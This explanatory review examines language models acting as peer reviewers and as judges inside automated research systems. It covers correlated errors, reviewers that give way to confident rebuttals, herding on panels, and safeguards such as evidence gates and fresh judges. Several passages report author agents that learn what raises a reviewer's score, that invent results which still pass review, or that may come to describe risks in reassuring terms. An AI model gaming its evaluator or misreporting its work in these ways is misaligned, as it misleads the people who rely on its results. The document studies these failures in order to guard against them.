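A model acting as area chair could in principle notice that its reviewers have all missed something. Newsroom America's summary of the study by Wei, Mueller and colleagues reports an experiment with nine models in this role. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper the conference had rejected after reading its AI reviews, but a majority rejected it after reading the human ones.

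If nine judges each made the wrong decision 30% of the time, independently of one another, all nine would be wrong on about one paper in 50,000. We should expect more joint mistakes than that even from people, because some papers are harder than others, but 11.2% is far above the rate for independent judges. Adding more model area chairs and taking a vote would not help with these papers, because the vote is already unanimous.

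The comparison between the two kinds of review is somewhat unfair to the AI reviews. The conferences' chairs based their decisions on the same human reviews, so anyone who reads those reviews is more likely to reach the same decision. The conference's decision is also not always right. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) notes that 23% of decisions changed when a second committee judged the same papers at NeurIPS 2021, so a second human committee might have agreed with the nine models on some of the disputed papers. The 5.8% roughly shows how often the models disagree with the conference even when they read the same reviews. The increase to 11.2% depends on who wrote the reviews.

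Better models may not stop reviewers from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across developers and designs. A panel of newer models may therefore make fewer mistakes but still share them. These results come from question answering and résumé screening, so the size of the effect in peer review may differ.

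Human panels can develop the same weakness. *Fighting Fire with Fire* argues that when several reviewers privately consult similar language models, their errors become correlated. The survey at ICML 2026 showed that a ban does not fully prevent this. An area chair who receives three matching reviews cannot easily tell whether the reviewers reached the same conclusion independently or all took it from one model.

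## Review loops inside automated research systems

In an automated research system, models write both the papers and the reviews. A conference uses reviews to decide whether to accept a finished paper, but a research system can also use them to choose among drafts, guide revisions or train the model that writes the next paper. If the reviewer is lenient, weak papers get through, and the system may also learn to keep weaknesses that the reviewer doesn't penalize.

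### Four uses of a review

Suppose a system writes a draft and its reviewer agent gives it a 5. The system can report the score and stop. It can pass the criticisms to the author agent, which revises the paper and resubmits it. It can write 99 more drafts and keep the highest-scoring one. Or its developers can use the score as a training reward, which makes the author model more likely to write whatever scores well.

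A final score may mislead the people who read it, but it doesn't change the paper. The other three uses push the system toward higher scores, so a flaw in the reviewer can push it in the wrong direction. For example, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts is probably better than average, but its score probably overstates its quality. Training has the widest effect, because a system that learns a trick for raising its scores will repeat it in every later paper.

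### The AI Scientist and its successor

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that proposes ideas in machine learning, edits and runs code, and writes up the results. GPT-4o then reviews the generated paper using the NeurIPS guidelines. It writes five reviews, refines them and combines them in a meta-review. The author side cannot reply to the reviews, which *The AI Scientist* lists as a limitation. This prevents it from correcting a misreading, but also from talking the reviewer out of a valid criticism.

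The original design also fed the scores of finished papers back to the model that proposes ideas. The developers skipped this step to save time, and the average review score did not fall. In the published runs, the review therefore only provided a final score.

One of the system's papers, written with Claude Sonnet 3.5, proposed a network with separate branches for the overall structure and fine detail of simple shapes. On one dataset, the network's error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reported as a 3.3% improvement. The paper also named the wrong hardware; the author agent had no way of knowing which hardware was used. The reviewer gave the paper a 5 and recommended rejection, but the printed review mentions neither mistake. It criticizes an unclear "autoencoder aggregator", although the printed code contains no autoencoder. The rejection was reasonable, but an author using the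 review to revise the paper would have tried to fix a component that doesn't seem to exist.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) no longer needs code templates written by people, and it explores many versions of an experiment in a branching search. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the system in more detail in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises the code, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and o4-mini produces five reviews and a meta-review. They describe no author reply to these reviews. Other models' judgements can shape the generated paper long before the final review. One model picks the most promising experiment at the end of each stage, and another rejects experiments with misleading plots.

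On ICLR papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training, the reviewer averaged 66% accuracy across accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers had the same average in the NeurIPS 2021 experiment with two committees, but with a lower rate of false acceptances and a higher rate of false rejections. The model accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the human false-acceptance rate was 17%. A system that relies on its reviewer to stop bad papers needs a low false-acceptance rate, which average accuracy does not measure.

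Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, after people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough to be accepted at the workshop, which took 70% of submissions. The researchers withdrew it as planned. They judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

### CycleResearcher: the score as a training reward

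In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used a reviewer model both to train an author model and to filter its drafts. They first trained the reviewer, CycleReviewer, on human reviews of about 4,200 ICLR papers. The author model then wrote three papers from the same list of references. CycleReviewer scored all three, and the highest- and lowest-scoring papers formed a training pair.

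Training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. If the author model π gives a paper *y* the probability π(*y* | *x*) after reading the references *x*, its training score is

r(*y*) = (β / |*y*|) × log π(*y* | *x*),

where |*y*| is the paper's length and β is a scaling constant. The model is trained to reduce

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − γ),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ is the lead that the winner should have. A second term helps to prevent repetitive text. Neither formula contains anything about whether a paper is true. The reviewer's ranking is the only information about quality, and in this case the reviewer had no real results to judge, because the author model invented them to speed up training.

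Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 5.12 to 5.36. Filtering had a much larger effect, raising the average to 7.02 when the system wrote 100 papers and kept the best. CycleReviewer gave accepted conference papers only 5.69.

Three human experts each read ten of the filtered papers and gave them an average score of 4.8, compared with 6.4 for papers accepted at ICLR 2024. That put the filtered papers 1.6 points below accepted papers, whereas CycleReviewer had put them 1.3 points above. The experts' gap is approximate because different people scored the ICLR papers, but it is too large to dismiss. Some of the improvement may still be real, since the experts gave papers by The AI Scientist only 3.6. They did not rate any unfiltered papers by CycleResearcher, so their scores don't show how much the filter helped.

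### Systems of 2026 that answer with experiments

The leading systems of 2026 can respond to a criticism by running new experiments. *AppliedScientist* starts from real papers, 25 that ICLR rejected and five borderline acceptances. In each of five rounds, the author agent reads the latest review, changes the code, runs experiments and rewrites the paper. The agent keeps all its earlier drafts and reviews, but the reviewer starts fresh each round and sees only the current manuscript and related literature. The author agent can answer the reviewer only by changing the paper. A full run costs about $65 per paper.

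*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) includes an author-side rebuttal agent that designs, codes and runs additional experiments when the reviewer criticises a draft. The cycle repeats until the score is good enough or the system reaches the round limit. A meta-review agent can then send the project back for changes to the idea itself.

*AI for Auto-Research* describes two more systems. ARIS ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed unsupported claims and raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 through repeated review and revision. FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours.

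| System | What the review does | How the author side can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Gives a final score | It cannot |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Gives a final score | No reply described |
| CycleResearcher | Supplies the training reward and picks the best draft | Only by writing another paper |
| LLM-REVal | Decides acceptance and guides revision | With a written rebuttal, then a revised paper |
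| AppliedScientist | Guides five revisions | With a revised paper and new experiments |
| ScientistTwo | Decides whether a draft needs more work | With new experiments and a revised paper |

### LLM-REVal: repeated revision and review

*LLM-REVal*, published in October 2025, studies model reviewers by following papers through up to six rounds of simulated review. It was not meant to produce useful research. Its research agent uses DeepSeek-R1 to generate ideas and DeepSeek-V3 to write and revise papers. To save time, the agent predicts the results of its experiments instead of running them.

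DeepSeek-R1 also plays every role in the review agent, which follows AgentReview's stages. These include a rebuttal, written by a simulated author within the review agent rather than by the research agent. A paper passes if its average score across the stages is at least 6. If it fails, the research agent revises it in line with the reviews and resubmits it.

The first round included 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, on ten topics, and 100 machine-written papers based on the same keywords.

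| | Human-written papers | Machine-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, round 1 | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted in round 1 | 49% | 78% |
| Revised for round 2 | 35 | 22 |
| Their average score before revision | 5.66 | 5.79 |
| Their average score after revision | 6.02 | 6.09 |
| Still not accepted at the end | 5% | none, after two revisions |

The language-model reviewers preferred papers with invented results to papers with real ones. Human annotators compared the 15 pairs in which the reviewers favoured the machine-written paper most, and preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%. These pairs were the most likely to contain reviewer mistakes, so the annotators' preference for human papers could be weaker across all 100 pairs.

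After one revision, scores rose by 0.36 points for human-written papers and 0.30 for machine-written ones. Part of this rise would probably have happened without any changes, because the revised papers were those with low first scores. Some of those scores were low by chance, and a second review would tend to bring them closer to the average. This could explain much of the rise for machine-written papers, which ended below their group's first-round average. It can't fully explain the rise for human-written papers, which ended slightly above theirs.

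Style may explain more of the score gain from revision. In a separate test, a language model polished the wording of 40% of the text in human-written papers while preserving the content, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point gain was about two-thirds of the gain from a full revision.

Human annotators compared the passages criticised in the first reviews with the new versions in all 22 revised machine-written papers. They set aside 56 issues that rewording could not fix and found an improvement in 81 of the remaining 174 (47%). *LLM-REVal* takes this as support for the higher scores, and it does show that the reviews led to better text. But the revisions improved only 35% of all 230 issues, and an improved passage may still leave the problem unsolved, as when it gives a clearer account of an experiment that never took place.

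### Papers about limitations and risks

The human papers that kept failing were disproportionately about biases, risks, adversarial attacks and limitations. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts also tended to get lower scores. Machine-written papers described the same subjects in consistently positive language, and their scores rose rather than fell with the number of negative words.

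One of the printed reviews suggests how this can happen. The paper examined whether language models make unfair predictions from tables of personal data, and tested some existing remedies. Two reviewers faulted it for proposing no new remedy, and one gave it a 4, partly because it mostly confirmed known biases. A study that measures a problem carefully can be valuable without solving it, but a reviewer that requires every paper to present a successful new method will give it a lower score.

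*LLM-REVal* concludes that model reviewers undervalue such work, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about writing style. The human ICLR reviewers gave the persistently low-scoring papers only about 5 out of 10, and ICLR accepted just one of them. Some may have had flaws that rewriting could not fix. Still, the pattern would be serious in a research system that learns from its reviewer's scores, because it could learn to avoid reporting risks or to describe them in reassuring terms.

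### Real improvement or a better fit to the reviewer

A higher score from the reviewer inside the loop can mean that the paper improved or that the author learned what raises this reviewer's scores. An outside reviewer, whose comments the author never sees, can help distinguish the two. The AppliedScientist team used Stanford Reviewer, an automated reviewer available online, as its outside reviewer. The average score from the system's own reviewer rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for each paper's best revision, a gain of 1.16 points. Stanford Reviewer's average rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65. All 30 papers reached at least 6 with the system's own reviewer, but only 19 did with Stanford Reviewer.

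If the two reviewers use their scales in the same way, a little over half of the gain carried over to a reviewer that the author was not trying to satisfy. But choosing each paper's best revision inflates both gains. Suppose five revisions are all as good as the original, and chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the five will average about 0.58 points above the original. Chance can't explain all of the gains, though, because both reviewers' scores also rose from one round to the next.

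*AppliedScientist* includes a control in which the author agent had the same tools but, instead of reviewer comments, received the same general instruction to improve the paper in every round. Scores rose much less than they did with reviewer comments. But only the system's own reviewer scored the control papers, and an author that reads a reviewer's comments should satisfy that reviewer better than one that doesn't. Running Stanford Reviewer on the control papers would show whether the feedback also improved the research.

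An outside model can still share the preferences of the reviewer inside the system, such as favoring machine-written prose. ScientistTwo has stronger evidence of real progress, because much of that evidence doesn't depend on any reviewer's opinion. The system tried to improve on published methods for 107 research problems and beat the human baseline on 86 of them, with an average relative gain of 25.2%. Its review scores are harder to interpret. For example, one paper received 8.0 from an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer and 6.5 from Stanford Reviewer.

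Researchers can also check whether a revision addresses each criticism. *AutoSupervision* (2026) gives a model a reviewer's concern, the authors' response and the revised manuscript, and asks it to judge whether the revision actually deals with the concern. The test cases come from journals that publish their reviews. This check can reveal that a score rose even though the main objection was not answered.

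### Two ways for a bad draft to pass

A review loop can let a paper through without improving it. For example, a draft might start with a score of 4.5 and need a 6 to pass. After each review, the author sends a confident reply with no new evidence. If each reply raises the score by 0.53 points, the average increase that Wang and colleagues measured after one such reply, the score rises to 5.03, then 5.56, then 6.09, and the draft passes after three rounds.

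This assumes that every reply works as well as the first, that the score never falls and that each round starts from the last score. Wang and colleagues tested only one round, so their experiment doesn't show whether the gains would continue. If each gain were half the previous one, the total could never exceed 1.06 points and the draft would not reach 5.6. The gains also can't build up if a new reviewer scores the paper from scratch each time without seeing the replies, as in AppliedScientist.

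The second calculation assumes no persuasion. Suppose a flawed draft has a 10% chance of passing any one review, and the system submits it up to ten times, stopping at the first success. The chance that it fails all ten reviews is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of passing.

Repeated attempts also make a pass less informative. If a sound draft has a 60% chance of passing each review and the flawed draft has a 10% chance, the sound draft is six times as likely to pass a single review. Over ten attempts, the sound draft is almost certain to pass at least once, but it is only about one and a half times as likely to do so as the flawed one. Anyone who sees only the successful review can't tell how many attempts came before it.

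The 65% figure assumes that the ten reviews are independent. If instead one flawed draft in ten always passed review and the other nine never did, the overall pass rate would be 10% however many reviews each draft received. Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes, since much of a model's judgement of a paper stays the same from run to run. Revising the draft between reviews makes the attempts more independent, even if the flaw remains.

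A reviewer that remembers its earlier scores can be persuaded gradually, while one that starts afresh gives the draft a new chance of acceptance each time. AppliedScientist's design prevents gradual persuasion but still gives the draft repeated chances. A 10% false-acceptance rate is also optimistic for some reviewers. The one that Yamada and colleagues tested accepted 52% of rejected ICLR papers on the first attempt, although not every rejected paper is seriously flawed.

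### When the critic runs on the author's model

A critic can catch an author's accidental slip, such as a miscopied number, even if both are the same model, because a second reading in a new session gives the model another chance to find it. A shared misconception is harder to catch. If the author treats an unfair comparison as standard practice, a critic with the same training is likely to do the same and raise no objection. Models' errors are correlated even across developers, and are probably more correlated between two copies of the same model.

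The systems differ in how far they separate the author from the reviewer. The AI Scientist always used GPT-4o as the reviewer, but used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 as authors. Its successor uses different models for writing code and for the final review, but both models, o3 and o4-mini, come from OpenAI. In CycleResearcher, the reviewer and the largest of three author models both started as Mistral-Large-2. In LLM-REVal, DeepSeek-R1 both proposed and reviewed the ideas. The main text of *AppliedScientist* does not name the author agent's model. Nam and colleagues assign each job in ScientistTwo to a separate agent, though separate agents can run on the same model.

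These systems offer little sign that reviewers give higher scores to papers from their own model. GPT-4o gave papers written with Claude higher average scores than papers written with GPT-4o in all three of The AI Scientist's research areas:

| Research area | Papers written with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Papers written with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Generating simple shapes | 3.82 | 3.70 |
| Language modelling | 4.05 | 3.25 |
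| How small models learn arithmetic | 3.44 | 2.92 |

CycleReviewer also gave its lowest average, 5.15, to the author that shared its base model, compared with 5.36 and 5.38 for the other two. In LLM-REVal, machine-written papers kept their advantage when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the reviewer. Reviewer models from several companies therefore favor machine-written papers, and switching to a different reviewer model won't necessarily remove that preference.

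None of this rules out shared blind spots. Claude's papers may have been better than GPT-4o's, and a reviewer can give its own model's paper a low score and still miss the most serious error. A direct test would take machine-written papers whose errors experts had identified, and have them reviewed by the model that wrote them and by an equally capable model from another developer. If the model that wrote the papers missed more of their errors than the other reviewer did, but found just as many errors in other models' papers, a shared blind spot would be the likely reason. LLM-REVal comes close to this test by changing the reviewer while keeping the papers the same, but it compares the reviewers' scores rather than the errors they missed.

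### Whether experiments can settle the dispute

Defenders of these systems can argue that a shared opinion matters less when the system can run code. If the author and the critic both believe a method is faster, a timing test can prove them wrong. This argument is strong for many of the complaints reviewers make. AppliedScientist resolved most weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons and weak evidence, and the rebuttal agent in ScientistTwo can produce results that a text-only author could only promise.

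An experiment can run without errors and still support a false conclusion. In The AI Scientist's language-modelling experiments, some programs accidentally let the model use information from the text it was supposed to predict. This improved its predictions, and rerunning the program would have given the same misleading result. A better test is to change only the later text and check whether the earlier predictions change, which they shouldn't. But someone has to suspect a leak to run that test, and a critic that shares the author's assumptions may miss it.

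The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds this weakness across the field. Systems increasingly check that an experiment finishes and reports a result, but they rarely check whether something else could explain the result, whether the experiment was large enough to detect an effect, or how many comparisons the system tried before finding a good one. The survey recommends rerunning an experiment with a single controlled change. ScientistTwo does something similar when it removes parts of a method to see which ones produce the gain.

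The reviewer also needs access to what happened in the experiment. AppliedScientist's reviewer reads the manuscript but not the code or logs, so it sees a new result only as the author reports it. Running an experiment doesn't help the reviewer if the author misreports the result.

Experiments are least useful in disputes about whether an idea is new or important. AppliedScientist resolved very few such weaknesses. Its developers checked the 17 objections that remained in the final reviews and found that 14 cited specific earlier work. All 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections. The reviewer was right to maintain these objections through five rounds of revision, and more experiments could not have made the ideas new.

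Mathematics is the main exception to these limits, because a program can sometimes check a proposed example or counterexample exactly. The check can show that a result is wrong even if the author and the critic share every misconception. In most other research, someone has to decide whether the experiment tests the claim.

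## Safeguards against capitulation and herding

A reviewer in an automated research system should withdraw its mistaken criticisms and keep its valid ones, whatever the author replies. Researchers have proposed several ways to achieve this but have tested few of them on peer review with rebuttals. Much of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as choosing between policies or labelling unsafe text.

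### Writing down the criticisms first

A reviewer can drop a criticism unnoticed if nobody recorded what would resolve it. Before the rebuttal arrives, the reviewer can list each criticism with its place in the paper, its seriousness and the kind of answer that would resolve it. For the Dual-AC paper, one entry might require the rebuttal to name an assumption that the earlier theorem needs and Theorem 2 does not. After the rebuttal, the reviewer marks each entry as resolved, partly resolved or open. An entry stays open if the rebuttal only calls the concern unfounded.

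NeurIPS encourages human reviewers to do part of this, but none of the experiments on model reviewers described so far compared reviews with and without such a list. *LLM-REVal* offers some indirect support. It used GPT-5 to sort criticisms by whether they reappeared in the second review. The human check of the revisions seems to have concentrated on those that did not. If so, of the 174 criticisms that rewording could have fixed, 93 disappeared although the authors had not addressed them.

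A drawback of the list is that a reviewer cannot foresee every good answer. If the authors show that a criticism rests on a misreading, the experiment it called for no longer matters, and a reviewer that still insists on it is being stubborn. An author agent that reads the conditions may also satisfy their wording without solving the problem, for instance by timing its method only on the dataset where the method runs fastest.

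### Requiring evidence for a change

A stricter rule, called an evidence gate, lets a reviewer withdraw a criticism or change its score only if it cites a passage in the paper or a new result. A change without valid evidence has no effect. This goes further than *ReviewerToo*, which asks its metareviewer to check claims against the paper.

The nearest test comes from outside peer review. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, had one model review another's choice among seven options. The right choice was the option with the best overall result among those that met a fixed requirement. Ali compared two rules for when the reviewer's recommendation took effect. Under the first, it always did. Under the second, it did only if the reviewer's written record correctly showed that the original choice broke the requirement and that the replacement met it. A program checked the record. Ali applied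 both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in results came from the rule.

In the first set of tasks, about policies for groups with conflicting preferences, the two reviewers (Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B) each replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones without the gate. The gate blocked all of these changes and allowed every repair that led to the best option. But it also blocked improvements to choices that met the requirement but weren't the best. In a second set of tasks, about public projects, this lowered the share of best choices in such cases by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral. Ali notes that the rule determines the direction of these effects, and the experiment measures their size.

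A gate for peer review would have a similar weakness. If it accepts only quoted passages and results, the authors can't use a good argument to correct a mistaken criticism about novelty. The gate should at least accept a checkable proof step as well. A program can confirm that a quoted passage exists, but not that it answers the criticism.

Ali also tried a gentler approach, in which the reviewer had explicit options to keep the choice, replace it or pass it to someone else. Qwen then kept all 48 correct choices, but also all 48 that it could have improved and 19 of the 48 that broke the requirement. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices. Neither model passed any cases to someone else. Stronger models may use these options better, but a system shouldn't rely on a reviewer agent to pass cases on.

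The gate also has to apply to individual criticisms, because scores respond weakly to evidence. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 papers and had three Claude models review them. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. *PaperAnchor* concludes that the reviewers saw the errors, but some may have repeated a number in their summary without noticing that it contradicted the rest of the paper. When the experiments and all the tables were missing, Claude Opus lowered its score by about 6 points and Claude Haiku did not lower it at all. A score is therefore a poor check on the figures in a rebuttal, but a research system that has the experiment's files can recompute them.

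### A fresh judge for disputed points

The fresh reviewer from the control conditions can also judge the dispute, since it has no first review to defend. It reads the paper and both sides' arguments without being told which arguments are the author's.

Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side comparisons support using a fresh judge, but the models still gave up 31% of their correct answers in that setting, so a fresh judge reduces capitulation without eliminating it. None of the peer-review studies described here tested a judge that doesn't know who wrote which side.

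A phrase like "our theorem" in a rebuttal reveals which side is the author's. To hide this, the system can restate each side as a plain claim ("Theorem 2 repeats an earlier result" and "Theorem 2 drops an assumption that the earlier result needs") and put the claims in random order. It should send both in the same message. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) reports that models deciding whether to approve something can favour unverified claims sent separately, which is how a rebuttal normally reaches a reviewer. The restatement may lose an important detail, so the judge should be able to look up the original text. Each disputed point also requires at least one more model call.

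### Logging drift and calling in a person

Wang and colleagues propose keeping a record of the whole exchange. After each reply, the system would log the reviewer's score, the weight it gives each criterion and how favourable its assessment is. If the total change since the first review exceeded a threshold, a person would check the exchange. Their experiment did not test this proposal.

The total change in score matters more than the change after each reply. If each confident reply raised the score by 0.53 points, the average in their experiment, an alarm set at one point per reply would never go off, while one set at one point in total would go off after the second reply. The second alarm would also go off if an author earned a two-point rise by running a missing experiment. A person can therefore use drift to choose which reviews to check, but not to determine whether the reviewer was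 right to change the score.

The threshold has to allow for chance variation in scores. For the steadier models that Vasu and colleagues tested, a paper's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If the reviewer scores the paper twice, independently, and the variation follows a bell curve, the second score will be more than a point higher about 8% of the time, even without a rebuttal. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a standard deviation of 1.24, the figure would be about 28%, and people would spend much of their time on false alarms. Guo calls for version control and validated thresholds wherever people use model reviews, since a threshold that suits one version of a model may not suit the next.

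Wang and colleagues also suggest adding randomness to the reviewer's replies and to how scores are combined, so that authors find it harder to learn what works. In a research loop, however, random scores give a system that can resubmit a weak paper another chance at a lucky result.

### DIAGPaper: using a rebuttal to improve the review

In DIAGPaper, which Zou and colleagues published in January 2026, an author agent argues with the reviewers so that the system can discard bad criticisms before a person reads the review. In most simulations the rebuttal is meant to raise a score, but DIAGPaper doesn't give one.

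The system first writes questions suited to the paper, such as whether the results include error margins, and gives each question to a separate reviewer agent. Each criticism comes with a category and a location in the paper. The author agent contests each criticism, and the system then discards those whose combined rating for validity and evidence is below 0.4. It ranks the rest by these ratings and by how often area chairs repeat criticisms of the same kind in their meta-reviews.

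Twelve reviewer agents produced 36 criticisms of a paper on antibody language models, and 14 survived. One reviewer complained that the paper left out alternative training objectives. The author agent pointed to the paper's justification and experiments, and the criticism's final rating was 0.32. Across all test papers, about 40% of criticisms survived.

Zou and colleagues tested the system on 100 papers from the dataset in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Experts had already checked the human reviews of these papers. The data contain 1,374 valid review segments and 364 invalid ones. In many of the invalid segments, the reviewer had misunderstood the paper or overlooked something it stated. An author agent can correct such mistakes from the paper's text alone.

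DIAGPaper's criticisms matched the valid human ones with an F1 of 50.2 out of 100. Removing the author agent lowered the score to 45.2, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. GPT-4o alone scored 46.2, so the argument between agents accounts for most of DIAGPaper's advantage.

The evidence that DIAGPaper avoids invalid criticisms is less clear. Zou and colleagues score each system by dividing its overlap with the invalid segments by a measure of how well it matches the valid ones, and DIAGPaper scores best. They don't report its raw overlap with the invalid segments, but it works out to about 40 from their other figures.

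| System | Match with valid criticisms (F1) | Match with invalid criticisms (F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAGPaper | 50.2 | about 40.0 | about 10 |
| GPT-4o alone | 46.2 | 41.1 | 5 |
| AgentReview | 41.2 | 37.7 | 3.5 |

DIAGPaper therefore favours valid criticisms more than the other systems do, but mostly because it finds more of them. Its overlap with invalid criticisms is only about a point lower than GPT-4o's. The comparison doesn't show how many valid criticisms the author agent discarded. The system discards about 60% of its criticisms, while only 21% of the human segments were invalid, so it must either start with a much higher share of invalid criticisms than people do or discard some valid ones.

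Three PhD students also judged 50 criticisms, from five systems, that matched nothing in the human reviews. They considered 88.9% of DIAGPaper's criticisms valid, compared with 71.4% of GPT-4o's, though each system contributed only a few. When DIAGPaper was wrong, it was usually too strict, for example demanding large experiments beyond the scope of the paper under review. It also takes longer to run than a single model and doesn't search the literature, so it can't settle disputes about novelty.

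A research system could use the same filter, but it would need a judge other than the author agent. In DIAGPaper, the author agent rates the criticisms it is arguing against. That is reasonable when the agent isn't rewarded for discarding them, but rewarding it for high scores would encourage it to call every criticism invalid.

### Keeping reviewers independent

The simplest protection against herding is to record each reviewer's score before it reads the other reviews, and to average those scores. Skipping discussion saves money and would lose little, judging by the eight-model study that Newsroom America summarised and the NeurIPS experiment with two committees. *The Cost Of Consensus* (2026) compared teams of ten copies of a small model on hard mathematics and knowledge questions. Copies that corrected their own work in isolation did better than copies that debated without guidance.

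A reviewer that has found a wrong sign in a proof needs a way to tell the rest of the panel. The system can let reviewers exchange criticisms while hiding their scores and recommendations. An experiment on safety checks shows that a visible verdict can badly distort a panel's vote. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), six models judged whether texts were harmful, first alone and then after a message from a peer. A majority vote wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless texts in the control condition, where the peer stayed silent, and all of them when the peer gave the wrong label.

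The average model's error rate in that experiment rose from 56.5% to 87.5%. Voting therefore helped while the peer was silent, because it cancelled some individual errors, but made things worse once every model had received the same wrong message. Differences between the models didn't protect them. Hiding verdicts removes that source of error, although a harsh review's tone can reveal its verdict. The 43% also shows that reviewers can be independent and still review badly.

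Mixing model families helps only as far as the families make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, ten such judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones, as the paper also reports. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even when the judges came from different companies.

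Averaging can't remove an error that all the reviewers share, so unanimous approval sometimes needs checking too. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests a system for panels that judge factual claims without looking anything up. When the panel accepts a claim but the risk of a shared mistake is high, the system sends the claim to a checker that consults evidence. In peer review, the checker could be a person or an agent that reruns the code.

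### Six remedies that did not restore independence

Wei, Mueller and colleagues tested six remedies on their panels of up to eight models. The remedies included using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses that the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores, though a remedy may have done one without the other.

Each of the three safeguards could plausibly fall short. More varied models can still share errors. Pointing out a missed weakness should improve a review, but if every reviewer gets the same hint, their judgements may become more alike. Telling reviewers not to conform may keep their scores apart, but it gives them no new information about the paper, so they may disagree without being more accurate. Wei, Mueller and colleagues consider model reviews useful for raising concerns and advise against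 letting a panel of models score papers without a person involved.

### The cost of never yielding

Telling the reviewer never to change its mind would also prevent capitulation, but the reviewer would then keep all its mistaken criticisms. Hamroun found that models recommended major revision or rejection for between 17.5% and 100% of published journal articles, depending on the model. If the model at 100% also never changed its recommendation, no author could satisfy it. In a research loop, the author agent would keep running experiments to fix problems that don't exist. *ReviewerToo* suggests the milder approach of adding calibration instructions or prompting reviewers to be more adversarial, but has not tested it.

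Discrimination, the gap between the withdrawal rates for mistaken and valid criticisms, shows the tradeoff. In the earlier example, reviewers A and B had 60 valid and 40 mistaken criticisms. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an evidence gate blocks 90% of their withdrawals of valid criticisms but also 30% of their withdrawals of mistaken ones, because some good answers aren't in a form the gate accepts.

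| Reviewer | Valid criticisms withdrawn | Mistaken criticisms withdrawn | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3% | 95% | 0.12 |
| A with the gate | 8.3% | 66.5% | 0.58 |
| B | 15% | 75% | 0.60 |
| B with the gate | 1.5% | 52.5% | 0.51 |
| Never yields | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gate greatly improves reviewer A, which withdraws criticisms after almost any rebuttal. It makes reviewer B slightly worse, because B already made few wrong withdrawals. A developer therefore has to measure how a reviewer responds to rebuttals before deciding whether to restrict it.

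A reviewer that never yields looks acceptable only when the first reviews are already very good. Suppose only 15 of the 100 criticisms are mistaken, about the rate that Ryu and colleagues found among the weaknesses in human reviews. Counting both valid criticisms withdrawn and mistaken ones kept, B makes between 16 and 17 errors without the gate and about 8 with it. The reviewer that never yields makes 15. If 40 of the 100 are mistaken, that reviewer makes 40 errors and B makes 19.

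### A protocol for a loop that can run experiments

The following protocol combines these safeguards for a research system whose author agent can run code. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Several reviewer agents score the draft separately. They should come from different developers, and none should run on the author agent's model. The system saves their scores and the exact model versions.

2. The system merges their criticisms into one list, without scores or the number of reviewers who raised each point. Each entry gives a location and the kind of answer that would resolve it.

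3. The author agent answers each entry by pointing to a passage, giving an argument, running an experiment or conceding. Before an experiment runs, the system records what will be measured and which result would support the criticism. A promise leaves the entry open.

4. A program checks that quoted passages exist and recomputes new numbers from the code and logs. It rejects any result that it can't trace to a run.

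5. A fresh judge reads the paper, the evidence and both sides of each remaining dispute, without knowing who wrote which. It can resolve an entry in a way that the list did not foresee, but it must give a reason. Disputes about novelty or importance that it can't settle from cited work go to a person.

6. New reviewers score the revised paper without seeing the exchange or the old scores. They also score the original draft, which shows how much of the rise is due to the revision and how much to a change of reviewers. The system limits the number of rounds and reports every attempt, including the failures.

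7. A person checks any paper whose score has risen by more than chance would explain while a serious criticism remains open. The person also checks a random sample of the papers that every reviewer accepted, since a shared error would raise no alarm.

The second and third steps partly conflict. Clear conditions make it harder for the reviewer to give in, but they also give the author agent a target, so the fresh judge should see the original criticism as well as the condition. Steps 5 and 6 add the most model calls, and a developer on a tight budget could use the fresh judge only for criticisms that would change the decision.

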